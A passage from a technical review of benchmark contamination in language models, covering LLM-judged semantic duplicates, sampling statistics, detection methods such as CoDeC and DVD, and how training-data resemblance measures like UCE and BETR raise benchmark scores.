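| Training problem asks for less | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Shared technique only | not used | 0 |
| Unrelated | 4.5 | 0 |

*Percentage of judgements that counted the pair as a semantic duplicate. The correct figure is 100 in the first two rows and 0 in the rest.*

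They conclude that the judge's errors make their figures too low, because it missed more real duplicates than it invented. This is a reasonable conclusion about the share of pairs that are duplicates. It is less secure for the share of items with at least one duplicate, because a single false alarm is enough to count an item. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts just one in 500 unrelated pairs. After 500 judgements, an item with no duplicates at all has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm:

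1 − (1 − 1/500)^500 ≈ 0.63

About 20 unrelated pairs are far too few to measure an error rate that low.

False alarms cannot explain most of the MBPP result. The search found duplicates for 90% of the items using at most five judgements per item, and an error rate of 4.5% could account for only about a fifth of the items. The 28% figure for CodeForces is similarly reliable, but the rise from 28% to 75.9% came from many more judgements and is more likely to include false alarms, although the second judging step should have removed some of them. An evaluator who repeats this kind of search could measure the false alarm rate by running the judge on a few thousand random pairs, almost none of which should be duplicates.

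Judging is also slow and expensive, so Spiesberger and colleagues trained two smaller open models to imitate the judge. On pairs held back from training, these models found 89% of the MBPP duplicates and 84% of the CodeForces ones, and about 97% of the pairs they flagged were correct, meaning that the original judge had also labelled them duplicates. The smaller models therefore inherit the judge's mistakes and its criteria for a duplicate.

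### What a 1% sample can show

A sample can easily miss duplicates that exist in the full data. If the pretraining corpus has k duplicates of an item, scattered at random, the chance that a 1% sample includes at least one is:

P = 1 − 0.99^k

| Duplicates in the full corpus | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 298 | 95% |

If the full corpus contains about 69 duplicates of a test item, the sample has an even chance of including at least one. An item with no match in the sample could therefore still have dozens of duplicates in the full corpus. One duplicate in the sample suggests roughly 100 in the full corpus, though a single find is a very rough basis for an estimate. This correction applies only to pretraining data, because the search covered all the post-training data.

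A clean result is more informative for a whole benchmark than for one item. MuSR has 250 murder mysteries. If each had one duplicate somewhere in the pretraining data, the chance that all 250 duplicates would fall outside the sample is 0.99^250, or about 8%. With three duplicates each, it is about 0.05%. If the search would have recognised a duplicate in the sample, the clean result for MuSR makes widespread duplication very unlikely, though it can't rule out a duplicate of any particular mystery.

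Spiesberger and colleagues also estimated how common duplicates are. For MBPP, 40% of the texts in the top 0.1% by similarity were duplicates of the item in question. Counting everything outside the top 0.1% as harmless gives:

0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004

About 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. The paper calls this estimate conservative, since the judge misses some duplicates and others may lie outside the top 0.1%.

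The rate applies to each item separately, so across 257 items it comes to about 10% of the training data if no example duplicates more than one item. Many examples probably do match several items, because MBPP has near-repeats of its own. For example, one exercise is to check whether two lists share an element, and another is to find the elements that two arrays share. Even allowing for this overlap, a figure near 10% isn't believable for general web text. The rate is more plausible for post-training data, which has many short coding exercises, and Spiesberger and colleagues use it to decide how many duplicates to add when they simulate that stage.

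### A broad definition finds more duplicates

The 75.9% figure depends on what the judge had to look for. For MBPP, the judge had to decide whether two texts describe the same programming task, while for CodeForces it had to decide whether seeing the training problem "could help solve the test problem". The second judging step used a similarly broad standard: whether the training problem gives significant insight into how to solve a major part of the test problem.

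The table breaks down the confirmed pairs by form, grouping the seven categories that Spiesberger and colleagues used into four.

| Form of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem, restated or translated | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| More general training problem | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| Complementary problem (for example, keeping items instead of removing them) | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Same algorithm, different problem | 63.2 | 42.9 |

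*Percentage of duplicate pairs.*

Counting only the first row would give a much lower contamination figure for CodeForces. That row has about 312 of the 1,150 confirmed pairs, which could cover at most 67% of the benchmark if each belonged to a different problem. The real share is probably much lower, because an affected problem has about three pairs on average. The figure for MBPP would change less, because each of its items has many more duplicates.

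Some of the broader matches are debatable. The task in item 125 of MBPP is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The task in the matching training example is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second. A model that has learned the standard method for the second problem still has to find that replacement, which is arguably the only hard part of item 125.

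In other cases the tasks match but the training answer is wrong. The task in item 82 is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a one-line C function that multiplies by (4/3). In C, dividing the integer 4 by the integer 3 gives 1, so the function returns the wrong volume. One CodeForces problem, a game in which two players take turns eating cakes, appears in the post-training data with a shortened statement. The training answer searches every possible set of remaining cakes, which would be far too slow for the problem's maximum of 5,000 cakes. A model might still learn something useful from either example, but neither is a semantic duplicate under a strict definition, which requires the training solution to also solve the test item.

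Yang and colleagues found a related difficulty in GSM8K. One test problem involves using Emil's age to find the ages of his father and brother, and a training problem does the same for Diane, Alex and Allison with different numbers. The two problems have the same steps but different answers, and Yang and colleagues left open whether this is contamination. If a report includes the judge's instructions and a breakdown by form, readers can apply a stricter definition.

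### A clean audit of agent training tasks

Searches of this kind sometimes find nothing. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated 1,535 tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. Before training, they compared the tasks with 3,251 evaluation instances from the 12 benchmarks they used, which include three versions of Terminal-Bench (a set of command-line tasks), customer service simulations and mathematics problems. They then trained a model on recordings of another model attempting the generated tasks, and the trained model scored higher than its base model on all 12 benchmarks.

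They selected candidate pairs by shared wording instead of embeddings. For each benchmark, the candidates were:

- every pair with an identical text or a shared run of 13 or 14 tokens (there were none)
- the 10 pairs with the highest TF-IDF similarity, which compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones
- the 5 pairs with the highest Jaccard similarity over 5-grams
- the 5 pairs with the most shared runs of eight mathematical symbols or words

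After removing repeats, they had 190 pairs for an LLM judge to review. The judge classified none as contaminated and none as uncertain.

The audit is good evidence against both copying and light rewording. The string search covered all 5 million possible pairs, and none shared a run of 13 tokens. A lightly reworded terminal task would normally keep its tools and many of its technical terms, so it would have a high TF-IDF similarity to the original. The highest similarity between any two tasks was 0.083, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

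This result is much weaker evidence about equivalent tasks in different words. The 190 pairs are about 0.004% of the total and involve at most 6% of the evaluation instances, so the judge had no candidate to assess for at least 94% of them. Shared vocabulary is also a poor way to find this kind of duplicate, and would probably have missed the Java program that matches MBPP's vowel-reversing exercise. An embedding search with five candidates per instance would have required about 16,000 judgements, which is feasible for a dataset of this size.

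The judge was also told to count a pair as contaminated only if one task was a copy or minor paraphrase of the other, or the same task with different names. Shared tools, domain knowledge and common patterns of work did not count. Most of the CodeForces duplicates in Olmo 3 have the same algorithm but a different problem statement, so a judge with these instructions might well not have counted them. The clean result for terminal tasks and the 75.9% for CodeForces therefore measure different kinds of overlap, and don't show that one dataset is cleaner than the other.

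Zou and colleagues compared only the task descriptions and did not search the 2,852 recordings that the model trained on, which include the other model's commands and reasoning. The audit also does not address similarity in the type of task. In both the training tasks and Terminal-Bench, agents receive written instructions and then work in a prepared computer environment. Zou and colleagues measured how far the word frequencies of the training tasks differ from those of each benchmark, but they did not use this measure to reach their verdict.

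### When the training data are closed

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can only examine the finished model. They usually test it for signs of memorization, such as unusually high confidence in the exact wording of a test item. Spiesberger and colleagues doubt that such tests can find the effects of semantic duplicates, because that wording wasn't in the training data. Two recent methods try to avoid this problem by using other signals.

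Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measure whether examples from a benchmark still help the model. Their method, CoDeC, first records the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of an item x. It then places one or more other items from the same benchmark in front of x and measures again:

Δ(x) = log-probability with the other items − log-probability without them

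For an unfamiliar benchmark, the extra items provide useful context, so Δ is usually positive. If the model has already learned the benchmark's style and content, the extra items add little and can interfere with what it has memorized, which makes Δ negative. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items with a negative Δ. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. They also recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark, because some very varied datasets score up to 60% even for models that were not trained on them.

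On models with known training data, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen contaminated case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%. This test was easier than a real audit because many of the training datasets were large general collections, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks and news. In a more convincing experiment, Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on chosen datasets, and the score for the dataset used in fine-tuning rose above 90% each time.

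A high CoDeC score doesn't show that test items were in the training data. A model fine-tuned on part of MMLU also had a high score on MMLU questions it had not been trained on, and Zawalski and colleagues say that training on closely related or synthetic data can have the same effect. CoDeC therefore responds to familiarity with a benchmark as a whole. It can help show whether a model specialises in that benchmark, but it can't distinguish semantic duplicates from distributional overlap.

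Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DVD*, test individual items. They sample 50 answers to the same question and calculate a difficulty score for each:

D = (sum of the 20 lowest token log-probabilities) / (number of tokens in the answer)

The test statistic is the variance of D across the 50 answers. Liang and colleagues expect a model that trained on a variant of the question to alternate between recalling a learned solution and improvising. If it recalls with probability π, and the two modes have average difficulties μ₁ and μ₂, the alternation adds π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₂)² to the variance. This term is absent if the model always improvises.

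To test the idea, they fine-tuned models on altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, Omni-MATH and SuperGPQA. The AUC for the Qwen models was between 0.67 and 0.77. DVD beat the seven older methods in 15 of 16 settings, and several of those methods did worse than guessing on SuperGPQA. But an AUC of 0.75 means the test ranks a contaminated item below a clean one a quarter of the time, which is too often to support a claim about any single item. Questions with many valid answers also produce varied responses even without contamination. And because some of the altered versions had new numbers, like the GSM8K problem about Diane, DVD partly detects practice on the same type of problem.

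The evidence is least encouraging for reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained such models on benchmark items, tested ten detection methods on them, and found that many did little better than guessing. If a developer does not release the training data, a test that detects no contamination is therefore only weak evidence that a reasoning model's score is free of it.

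## Measuring how closely a corpus resembles a benchmark, and what the resemblance is worth

Evaluators measure distributional overlap by comparing statistics of the entire corpus with those of the entire benchmark. These statistics are easy to compute, but estimating how many points a given degree of resemblance adds to a benchmark score is much harder. The best evidence comes from researchers who chose pretraining data to resemble a test and then trained models on it.

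### Comparing word frequencies

The simplest approach is to count words. Kim and colleagues, whose 13-gram audit appears in an earlier section, use a measure called unigram cross-entropy (UCE). A unigram is a single word, so the measure ignores word order. If Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) is the corresponding share for the corpus, then:

UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

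The sum runs over every word in the benchmark. The term −log₂ P(w) is large when the corpus rarely uses w, so UCE is high when the benchmark's common words are rare in the corpus. UCE is measured in bits, and a lower value means a closer match.

Suppose a benchmark uses only three words, and two corpora use the same words in other proportions.

| Word | Benchmark (Q) | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|---|
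| list | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| function | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| number | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

UCE for corpus A = ½ × 2 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.75 bits

UCE for corpus B = ½ × 3 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 0.415 ≈ 2.35 bits

Corpus A is the closer match. A corpus with exactly the benchmark's proportions would score 1.5 bits, which is the benchmark's own entropy, H(Q). The excess over H(Q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

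UCE(Q, P) = H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)

The KL divergence is 0.25 bits for corpus A and about 0.85 bits for corpus B. The benchmark's entropy, H(Q), differs by up to 1.86 bits among the benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used, so we can use UCE to rank corpora against one benchmark but not to tell which of two benchmarks a corpus resembles more.

A word that never occurs in the corpus would make UCE infinite, so Kim and colleagues count each missing word as if it had occurred once. This hardly matters in practice, because large corpora contain nearly all of a benchmark's words and differ in how often those words occur. In Kim and colleagues' data, the missing words contributed less than 0.14% of the total.

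### Other measures, and how they disagree

Several other measures are in common use:

- **TF-IDF cosine** multiplies each word's frequency by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists of weighted frequencies.
- **Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares each collection with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2. It equals ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), lies between 0 and 1 bit, and is the same in both directions. In the three-word example it is 0.06 for corpus A and 0.20 for corpus B.
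- **MAUVE** converts passages from both collections into embeddings, groups similar passages, and compares how often each collection falls into each group. A score near 1 means the two are nearly identical.
- **The classifier two-sample test** trains a classifier to tell which collection a text came from, then tests it on new texts. If it does no better than guessing, the collections are indistinguishable by the features it uses.

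These measures tend to agree when collections differ in only one respect. Researchers pretrained small models on mixtures of English and Japanese web text, varied the share of Japanese, and measured how much adding translated sentence pairs to pretraining helped. The pairs helped more when the web text was less like them. Jensen–Shannon divergence, MAUVE and the classifier test all correlated with this benefit at above 0.85 in absolute value.

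The agreement did not hold when the researchers compared a general web corpus with three unrelated domains. Including domain data in pretraining helped most for symbolic music, less for mathematical proofs and least for chemistry. Jensen–Shannon divergence and MAUVE predicted this order poorly, and the classifier test nearly reversed it, with a correlation of −0.98, compared with 0.90 in the Japanese experiment. Three domains are too few to rely much on any correlation, but the classifier test also rated music notation as the domain closest to ordinary web text, which is hard to believe. The classifier separated even music from web text almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.988, so its ranking of the domains depended on tiny differences near the maximum.

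Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, trained a simple classifier that distinguished benchmark examples from web text with 99.5% accuracy. Almost any web corpus would look completely unlike the benchmark by this test, probably because a question with a short answer has a recognisable layout, whatever its subject.

They also used this classifier to choose pretraining documents, and the resulting model averaged 59.7% on ten benchmarks. A second classifier, trained to predict which web documents rank closest to individual benchmark examples, was right only 75.6% of the time, but the model trained on its choices averaged 62.3%. How easily a classifier can separate two collections is therefore a poor predictor of whether training on one helps with the other.

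### Ranking corpora for one benchmark

Kim and colleagues tested whether UCE predicts scores by training models from scratch on different corpora with the same recipe. The table shows results on two benchmarks for their largest models, which have 3.36 billion parameters and were trained on 60 billion tokens. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short description.

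| Corpus | ARC-Easy: UCE | ARC-Easy: accuracy | HellaSwag: UCE | HellaSwag: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 73.7 | 11.21 | 46.6 |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 70.2 | 11.06 | 48.5 |
| C4 | 11.65 | 60.8 | 11.04 | 49.0 |

*UCE in bits, accuracy in percent.*

C4 is the oldest of the three corpora and has the weakest reputation. It is far behind on ARC-Easy but slightly ahead on HellaSwag, and UCE predicts both rankings. This reversal would be hard to explain by the general quality of each corpus.

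UCE ranked the three corpora correctly on all nine benchmarks. The same measure with word pairs instead of single words ranked them correctly on seven, as did plain cosine similarity of word frequencies. TF-IDF cosine was correct on one, about what guessing would give, since three corpora can be ordered in six ways. One possible reason is that TF-IDF gives little weight to common words, which make up most of any test.

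The perfect record is weaker evidence than it appears, because the corpora fall into only three different orders across the nine benchmarks, and on MMLU the models scored 24–25%, no better than guessing. Including the fourth corpus, OpenWebText, also adds an exception. For the smallest models, OpenWebText has a slightly lower UCE than C4 on SWAG, a test similar to HellaSwag, but accuracy is about 1 point lower with OpenWebText.

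### Choosing pretraining data by its words

Corpora differ in more than word frequencies, so Kim and colleagues also varied UCE within a single corpus. They pooled the words of seven benchmarks (HellaSwag, SWAG, SciQ, OpenBookQA, PIQA and the two parts of ARC) to get the target distribution Q. For each document in the corpus, they calculated how UCE would change if they removed that document alone. They then discarded the documents whose removal would lower UCE the most.

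In the three-word example, suppose corpus B has 800 words and a single document supplies 400 of its 600 uses of "number". Removing that document changes the proportions to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 and lowers UCE from 2.35 to 1.75 bits. The filter would therefore discard the document, without checking whether any of its text resembles a test item.

Kim and colleagues made subsets of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu that kept between 20% and 80% of each corpus. They trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from each subset and each full corpus, with three runs for each. They also tested the models on four benchmarks outside the target: LAMBADA, CommonsenseQA, BoolQ and SocialIQA.

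| Share of documents kept | DCLM: UCE | DCLM: seven targets | DCLM: four others | FineWeb-Edu: UCE | FineWeb-Edu: seven targets | FineWeb-Edu: four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.08 | 58.9 | 46.6 | 11.25 | 59.1 | 42.6 |
| 80% | 10.93 | 61.0 | 46.0 | 11.07 | 61.1 | 43.3 |
| 60% | 10.87 | 61.9 | 47.3 | 11.00 | 61.3 | 43.8 |
| 40% | 10.84 | 62.2 | 46.3 | 10.94 | 61.7 | 43.2 |
| 20% | 10.80 | 62.5 | 46.2 | 10.88 | 61.9 | 43.4 |

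*UCE against the seven target benchmarks, in bits, and average accuracy in percent.*

On DCLM, accuracy on the target benchmarks rose almost linearly, by about 14 percentage points per bit of UCE reduction. On FineWeb-Edu, the slope was about 8 points per bit, and most of the gain came from discarding the first 20% of documents. These per-bit figures are extrapolations, because the filter reduced UCE by only 0.27 bits on DCLM and 0.36 on FineWeb-Edu. A safer summary is that a reduction of 0.1 bits went with a gain of roughly 1 point.

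Although the target includes seven benchmarks, HellaSwag and SWAG supply 84% of the words in Q because they have much more text than the others. The filter therefore mostly favours documents with the vocabulary of everyday scenes.

### Why removing duplicates leaves the gain

Kim and colleagues used the two kinds of removal described earlier to check whether copied test items could explain the gain. Dropping the matching test items changed the gain over a random selection of documents by at most 0.05 percentage points in each of four comparisons (two corpora at two model sizes). A larger change was unlikely because only about 0.4% of the items were affected.

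Retraining is more informative. After the matching DCLM documents were removed and the filter was applied again, newly trained models showed a gain of 3.40 pp, compared with 4.13 pp for the corresponding models before the removal. About 0.5 pp of the 0.73 pp decrease comes from a higher score for the randomly selected control. Repeated runs of the same model differ by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 pp, so a change of this size could easily be chance.

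The gain survives because the filter used only the word counts of the test items, which are nearly the same for any large set of questions from the same source. When Kim and colleagues recomputed Q from the benchmarks' training questions alone, the UCE difference between the filtered and random subsets of DCLM was 0.267 bits instead of 0.274. Deleting every copied test question from the corpus would therefore leave nearly all the resemblance.

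Kim and colleagues conclude that their tests rule out contamination as an explanation for the gain. Their evidence is convincing for verbatim copies, but a 13-word search misses most semantic duplicates, and they did not search for these separately. Choosing documents that share a benchmark's vocabulary might also bring in more reworded test items. On a test like SciQ, a page that explains the relevant fact could help a model answer a question without duplicating the test item. The experiments don't show how much of the gain came from reworded items, from relevant facts, or from practice with the style of the text.

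### Choosing pretraining data by its meaning

Mizrahi and colleagues used embeddings for the same purpose. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), has four steps:

1. Compute embeddings for the training examples of the target benchmarks and for a sample of 10 million web documents.
2. Have each benchmark example rank the documents by cosine similarity, and give each document the best rank it gets from any example.
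3. Train a fast classifier to predict whether a document would be in the top 10%, and run it on the whole corpus.
4. Keep the highest-scoring documents until they make up 10% of the corpus's tokens.

The researchers used BETR to select training data for ten standard benchmarks and compared the result with DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing selection from the same web pages. Models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, averaged 66.5% on the ten benchmarks with BETR's selection and 64.8% with DCLM-Baseline. Estimates from more than 500 smaller models suggest that BETR needs only about 55% of the computation to match DCLM-Baseline on these benchmarks.

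On 39 other benchmarks, the BETR model did worse, averaging 44.2% against 46.3% for the DCLM-Baseline model. A developer who reported only the ten standard benchmarks could truthfully claim a gain of 1.7 points for a model that was 2.1 points worse on a much broader set.

The effect is stronger when the target is a single benchmark. The table shows some results for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions.

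| Benchmark that the data resemble | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 |
| All ten benchmarks | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 |

*Accuracy in percent.*

These models have the same size and amount of training, and their data come from the same pool of web pages. Their MMLU scores still range from 28.7%, slightly better than guessing, to 53.0%, because each model was trained on a different selection of documents from that pool.

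Again, duplicates explain very little. Mizrahi and colleagues normally removed documents that shared n-grams with the test items. Skipping this step raised the average from 62.3% to 62.5%. Targeting the test questions with BETR instead of the training questions gave 62.4%. Even the highest-ranked documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest benchmark example, below the 0.8 that some duplicate filters require. As with UCE, nobody used an LLM judge to search the chosen documents for semantic duplicates.

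The BETR researchers repeated the comparison on Nemotron-CC, a web corpus in which nearly a third of the tokens come from a model that rephrased existing pages. BETR again did best on its targets and worse elsewhere. They did not decontaminate this corpus, so reworded test items could have affected the results, though the similar pattern on both corpora is reassuring.

Developers can choose training data to suit benchmarks without using a method like BETR. The developers of DCLM-Baseline tried several sets of example documents and kept the one that led to the best benchmark scores. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that most work on data selection does something similar, and that BETR only makes the target explicit. If so, a model trained on a popular public corpus may have some benchmark-specific advantage that the model's developer never sought.

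### How much of the gain reaches other tests

Kim and colleagues also ran BETR on their own seven target benchmarks, so the two methods can be compared directly. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a random selection from the same corpus, averaged over three training runs.

| Corpus and model size | UCE filter: seven targets | UCE filter: four others | BETR: seven targets | BETR: four others |
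|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, 1.34 billion | +3.64 | −0.35 | +4.11 | −5.22 |
| DCLM, 3.33 billion | +3.31 | +0.81 | +2.58 | −5.10 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1.34 billion | +2.73 | +0.80 | +1.51 | −3.11 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 3.33 billion | +1.84 | +0.76 | +0.39 | −3.78 |

*Changes in percentage points.*

With the UCE filter, accuracy on the other tests rose slightly in three cases and fell slightly in one. The standard errors are roughly 0.3 to 0.6 pp, so the fall could be chance, and the rises are modest evidence of a real benefit. Subtracting the second column from the first, as in the earlier example of splitting a gain, puts the benchmark-specific part of the gain at 1.1 to 4.0 pp. With BETR, accuracy on the other tests fell by 3 to 5 pp in every case.

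These averages depend heavily on LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage from a novel. BETR lowered the LAMBADA score by 10 to 19 pp and changed each of the other three by at most 2.3 pp. A selection aimed at science questions and everyday scenes probably leaves out a lot of fiction. The UCE filter raised the LAMBADA score by 2.0 to 3.7 pp, so it helped with at least one test outside its target.

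CommonsenseQA, however, was too hard to show much change, like TrueDetective in the earlier example. Every model scored about 20%, the score expected from guessing among five options, so the gain may look more specific to the benchmark than it is. The 39 benchmarks that Mizrahi and colleagues used are a better check of how broad a gain is. LAMBADA was among their targets, so it can't have caused the 2.1-point loss they found.

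The comparison also shows the limits of UCE as a measure of resemblance. On DCLM, BETR lowered UCE by 0.09 bits and the UCE filter lowered it by 0.25. Yet for the smaller model, BETR produced the larger gain on the targets. At 14 pp per bit, a drop of 0.09 bits would correspond to a gain of 1.3 pp, but the actual gain was 4.1 pp. Another filter, based on runs of three words, lowered UCE by a third less than the single-word filter but led to exactly the same accuracy. Training data can therefore become much more useful for a benchmark with little change in UCE, so an evaluator who finds that UCE barely moved can't conclude that resemblance contributed nothing to a gain.

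### Why the gains are an upper bound

Kim and colleagues describe their gains as an upper bound on the effect of resemblance "under a known target", because their filter had the word frequencies of the same benchmarks they later used for testing. A developer who doesn't know which tests or tasks the model will face has to guess, and would expect a smaller gain. BETR exceeded the bound in one of the four cases, so it isn't a limit on how far a score can be inflated.

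To test a different target, they reran the filter with the words of BoolQ, SocialIQA and LAMBADA and trained 3.33-billion-parameter models. Accuracy on these three tests rose by 1.20 pp with DCLM and 1.85 pp with FineWeb-Edu. Data aimed at the original seven benchmarks had raised it by nearly as much, 1.02 and 1.30 pp. But on the original seven, models trained on the new selection scored about 1.7 pp lower than models trained on random documents, while those trained on the old selection had scored 3.31 pp higher with DCLM and 1.84 pp higher with FineWeb-Edu.

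The text selected for the original seven benchmarks also helped on the new tests, but the text selected for the new tests didn't help on the original ones. Better text quality alone doesn't explain this, because both selections should then have helped on both sets of tests. Nor does matching the target's words, since the original selection shouldn't then have helped so much with the new tests. Some of the documents chosen for the original benchmarks were probably useful for many kinds of reading, and others mainly for those benchmarks.

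Targeting many benchmarks seems to reduce the loss in performance on benchmarks outside the target. When Mizrahi and colleagues aimed BETR at the 39 other benchmarks, the model averaged 65.0% on the ten standard ones, slightly above DCLM-Baseline's 64.8%, although the selection had used none of their questions. The ten benefited only when the target included more than about five benchmarks. On the 39 targeted benchmarks, the model scored 46.4%, 0.1 points above DCLM-Baseline. With so many targets, BETR may be selecting something close to generally useful text, which existing filters already do fairly well.

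It is unclear how much of this applies to finished chatbots and agents. Kim et al. and Mizrahi et al. mainly tested models straight after pretraining. In most of the tests, a model picks the answer it assigns the highest probability, and word frequencies directly affect these probabilities. A model that writes out its reasoning might depend less on word frequencies. Mizrahi et al. also found that larger training runs do best with lighter filtering. The best share of tokens to keep rose from about 3% to about 30% as computation grew a thousandfold.

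An experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model suggests that the effect persists at larger scale. Kim and colleagues continued the model's pretraining in two separate runs, one on a standard mixture of 2 trillion tokens and the other on 200 billion tokens with a filtered web portion. The MMLU score rose from 71.2% to 75.6% with the standard mixture and to 74.3% with the filtered one. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, both reached about 48.7%. The filtered run got most of the benchmark gain from a tenth of the data. They trained each version only once and reported no other benchmarks, so it isn't known whether the model's other abilities improved as much.

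### The same effect in fine-tuning

Resemblance can matter even more in fine-tuning, because the datasets are small and often cover a single type of task. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, fine-tuned two models to choose from a list of options. One of their training sets was for intent classification, which means recognising what a user wants. They removed every training example that shared 13 consecutive words, or a whole sentence of at least six words, with any test.

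Both models improved on Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories, but did worse on MMLU. The larger model rose from 69.0% to 76.7% on Banking77 and fell from 77.1% to 73.1% on MMLU. The smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, rose from 22.2% to 64.0% on Banking77 and lost 1.6 points on MMLU.

Customers' questions are often shorter than 13 words, so the filter could easily have missed reworded ones. But reworded test items alone are unlikely to account for a gain of 42 points. A small model that has never sorted questions into 77 banking categories can learn a lot from any examples of the task. The gain would be inflation only if a developer presented it as evidence of better general judgement.

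### When resemblance fails to predict scores

Measuring how much a benchmark resembles the training data may not be a reliable way to estimate inflation, although these experiments might suggest that it is. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, tested a version of this idea and found little support for it. They compared two pretraining corpora, C4 and the Pile, with the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of hard tests. Their six measures of similarity included KL divergence over pairs of tokens, MAUVE and the cosine similarity of embeddings. None had a statistically significant correlation with the scores of any of the three models tested, and the measures did not correlate significantly with one another.

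But the test was not very sensitive. Yauney and colleagues calculated 30 correlations, so they required p < 0.0017 for each one to limit false alarms. Judging from their p-values, they had only about 16 tasks, so a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.7 in size to count as significant. The strongest was −0.67, between KL divergence and the scores of Flan-T5 XL, in the expected direction. Yauney and colleagues say that they have not disproved the idea, only made it less likely that similarity is the main factor.

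A stronger argument is that tasks differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to their text. Yauney and colleagues gave a model posts from two online forums, one about bicycles and one about theoretical computer science. The model could often tell which forum a post came from, but it did no better than chance at telling whether the post had appeared before or after noon. Both tasks used posts from the same source, so their similarity to the pretraining data was nearly the same.

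When they held the task constant, similarity did predict performance. They translated the forum task into several languages, and the model, which had trained mostly on English, did best in English. Its accuracy declined steadily as they translated a larger share of each post. This fits the results for UCE and BETR, where the researchers also kept the tests fixed and varied only the data. In 2023, Yauney and colleagues had suggested testing whether similarity causes better performance by pretraining on data built to be more or less similar to particular tasks.

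They also found that, within a task, the questions a model answered correctly were no closer to any document in its pretraining data than the ones it got wrong. The next section describes a related null result from training on texts that are similar to test items but not duplicates of them.

UCE failed to rank the corpora correctly on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. DCLM had the lowest UCE for this test, but the 1.33-billion-parameter model trained on it scored only 61.0%, while models of the same size trained on C4 and FineWeb-Edu scored 80.5% and 80.9%. Grammar depends on word order, which UCE ignores. UCE also failed to rank the corpora on MathQA, a set of arithmetic problems, but that result is harder to interpret because the three corpora had almost the same UCE and every model scored close to the 20% expected from guessing.

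A similarity measure is therefore most useful for comparing two versions of the training data against the same benchmark. An evaluator could compute UCE before and after a developer adds a dataset, for both the target benchmark and a control benchmark. Comparing random halves of the original corpus would show how much the measure varies by chance. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the filter lowered UCE by 0.25 to 0.39 bits for the target benchmarks and changed it by no more than 0.04 bits for the others. A similar difference after adding a new dataset would be a good reason to expect a benchmark-specific gain, but estimating the size of that gain still requires training a model and testing it on both benchmarks.

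## Training on equivalents of some test items and scoring the others

Creating a kind of overlap deliberately is the most direct way to measure how much it raises scores. An evaluator splits a benchmark in half, makes duplicates of the items in one half, fine-tunes a model on the duplicates, and scores it on the original items of both halves and on a control benchmark.

### How the duplicates were made

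Spiesberger and colleagues ran this experiment on Olmo 3 Instruct with three benchmarks, and made the semantic duplicates differently for each:

- **MuSR:** Each murder mystery comes with a logic tree of the facts behind the story, and the solver has to pick the murderer from two suspects. The mildest version keeps the tree and tells a new story. The second changes one branch, about a suspicious fact, and the third changes every branch about the innocent suspect. The murderer stays the same.
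- **ZebraLogic:** Claude models reworded the puzzles or replaced their categories (colours became shapes, for example), and a program shuffled the clues. Some versions combine these changes.
- **MBPP:** Claude Opus 4.5 wrote five rewordings of each question and several different Python solutions, which had to pass the benchmark's own tests.

Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote step-by-step answers to train Olmo 3. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each score is an average over eight answers per item.

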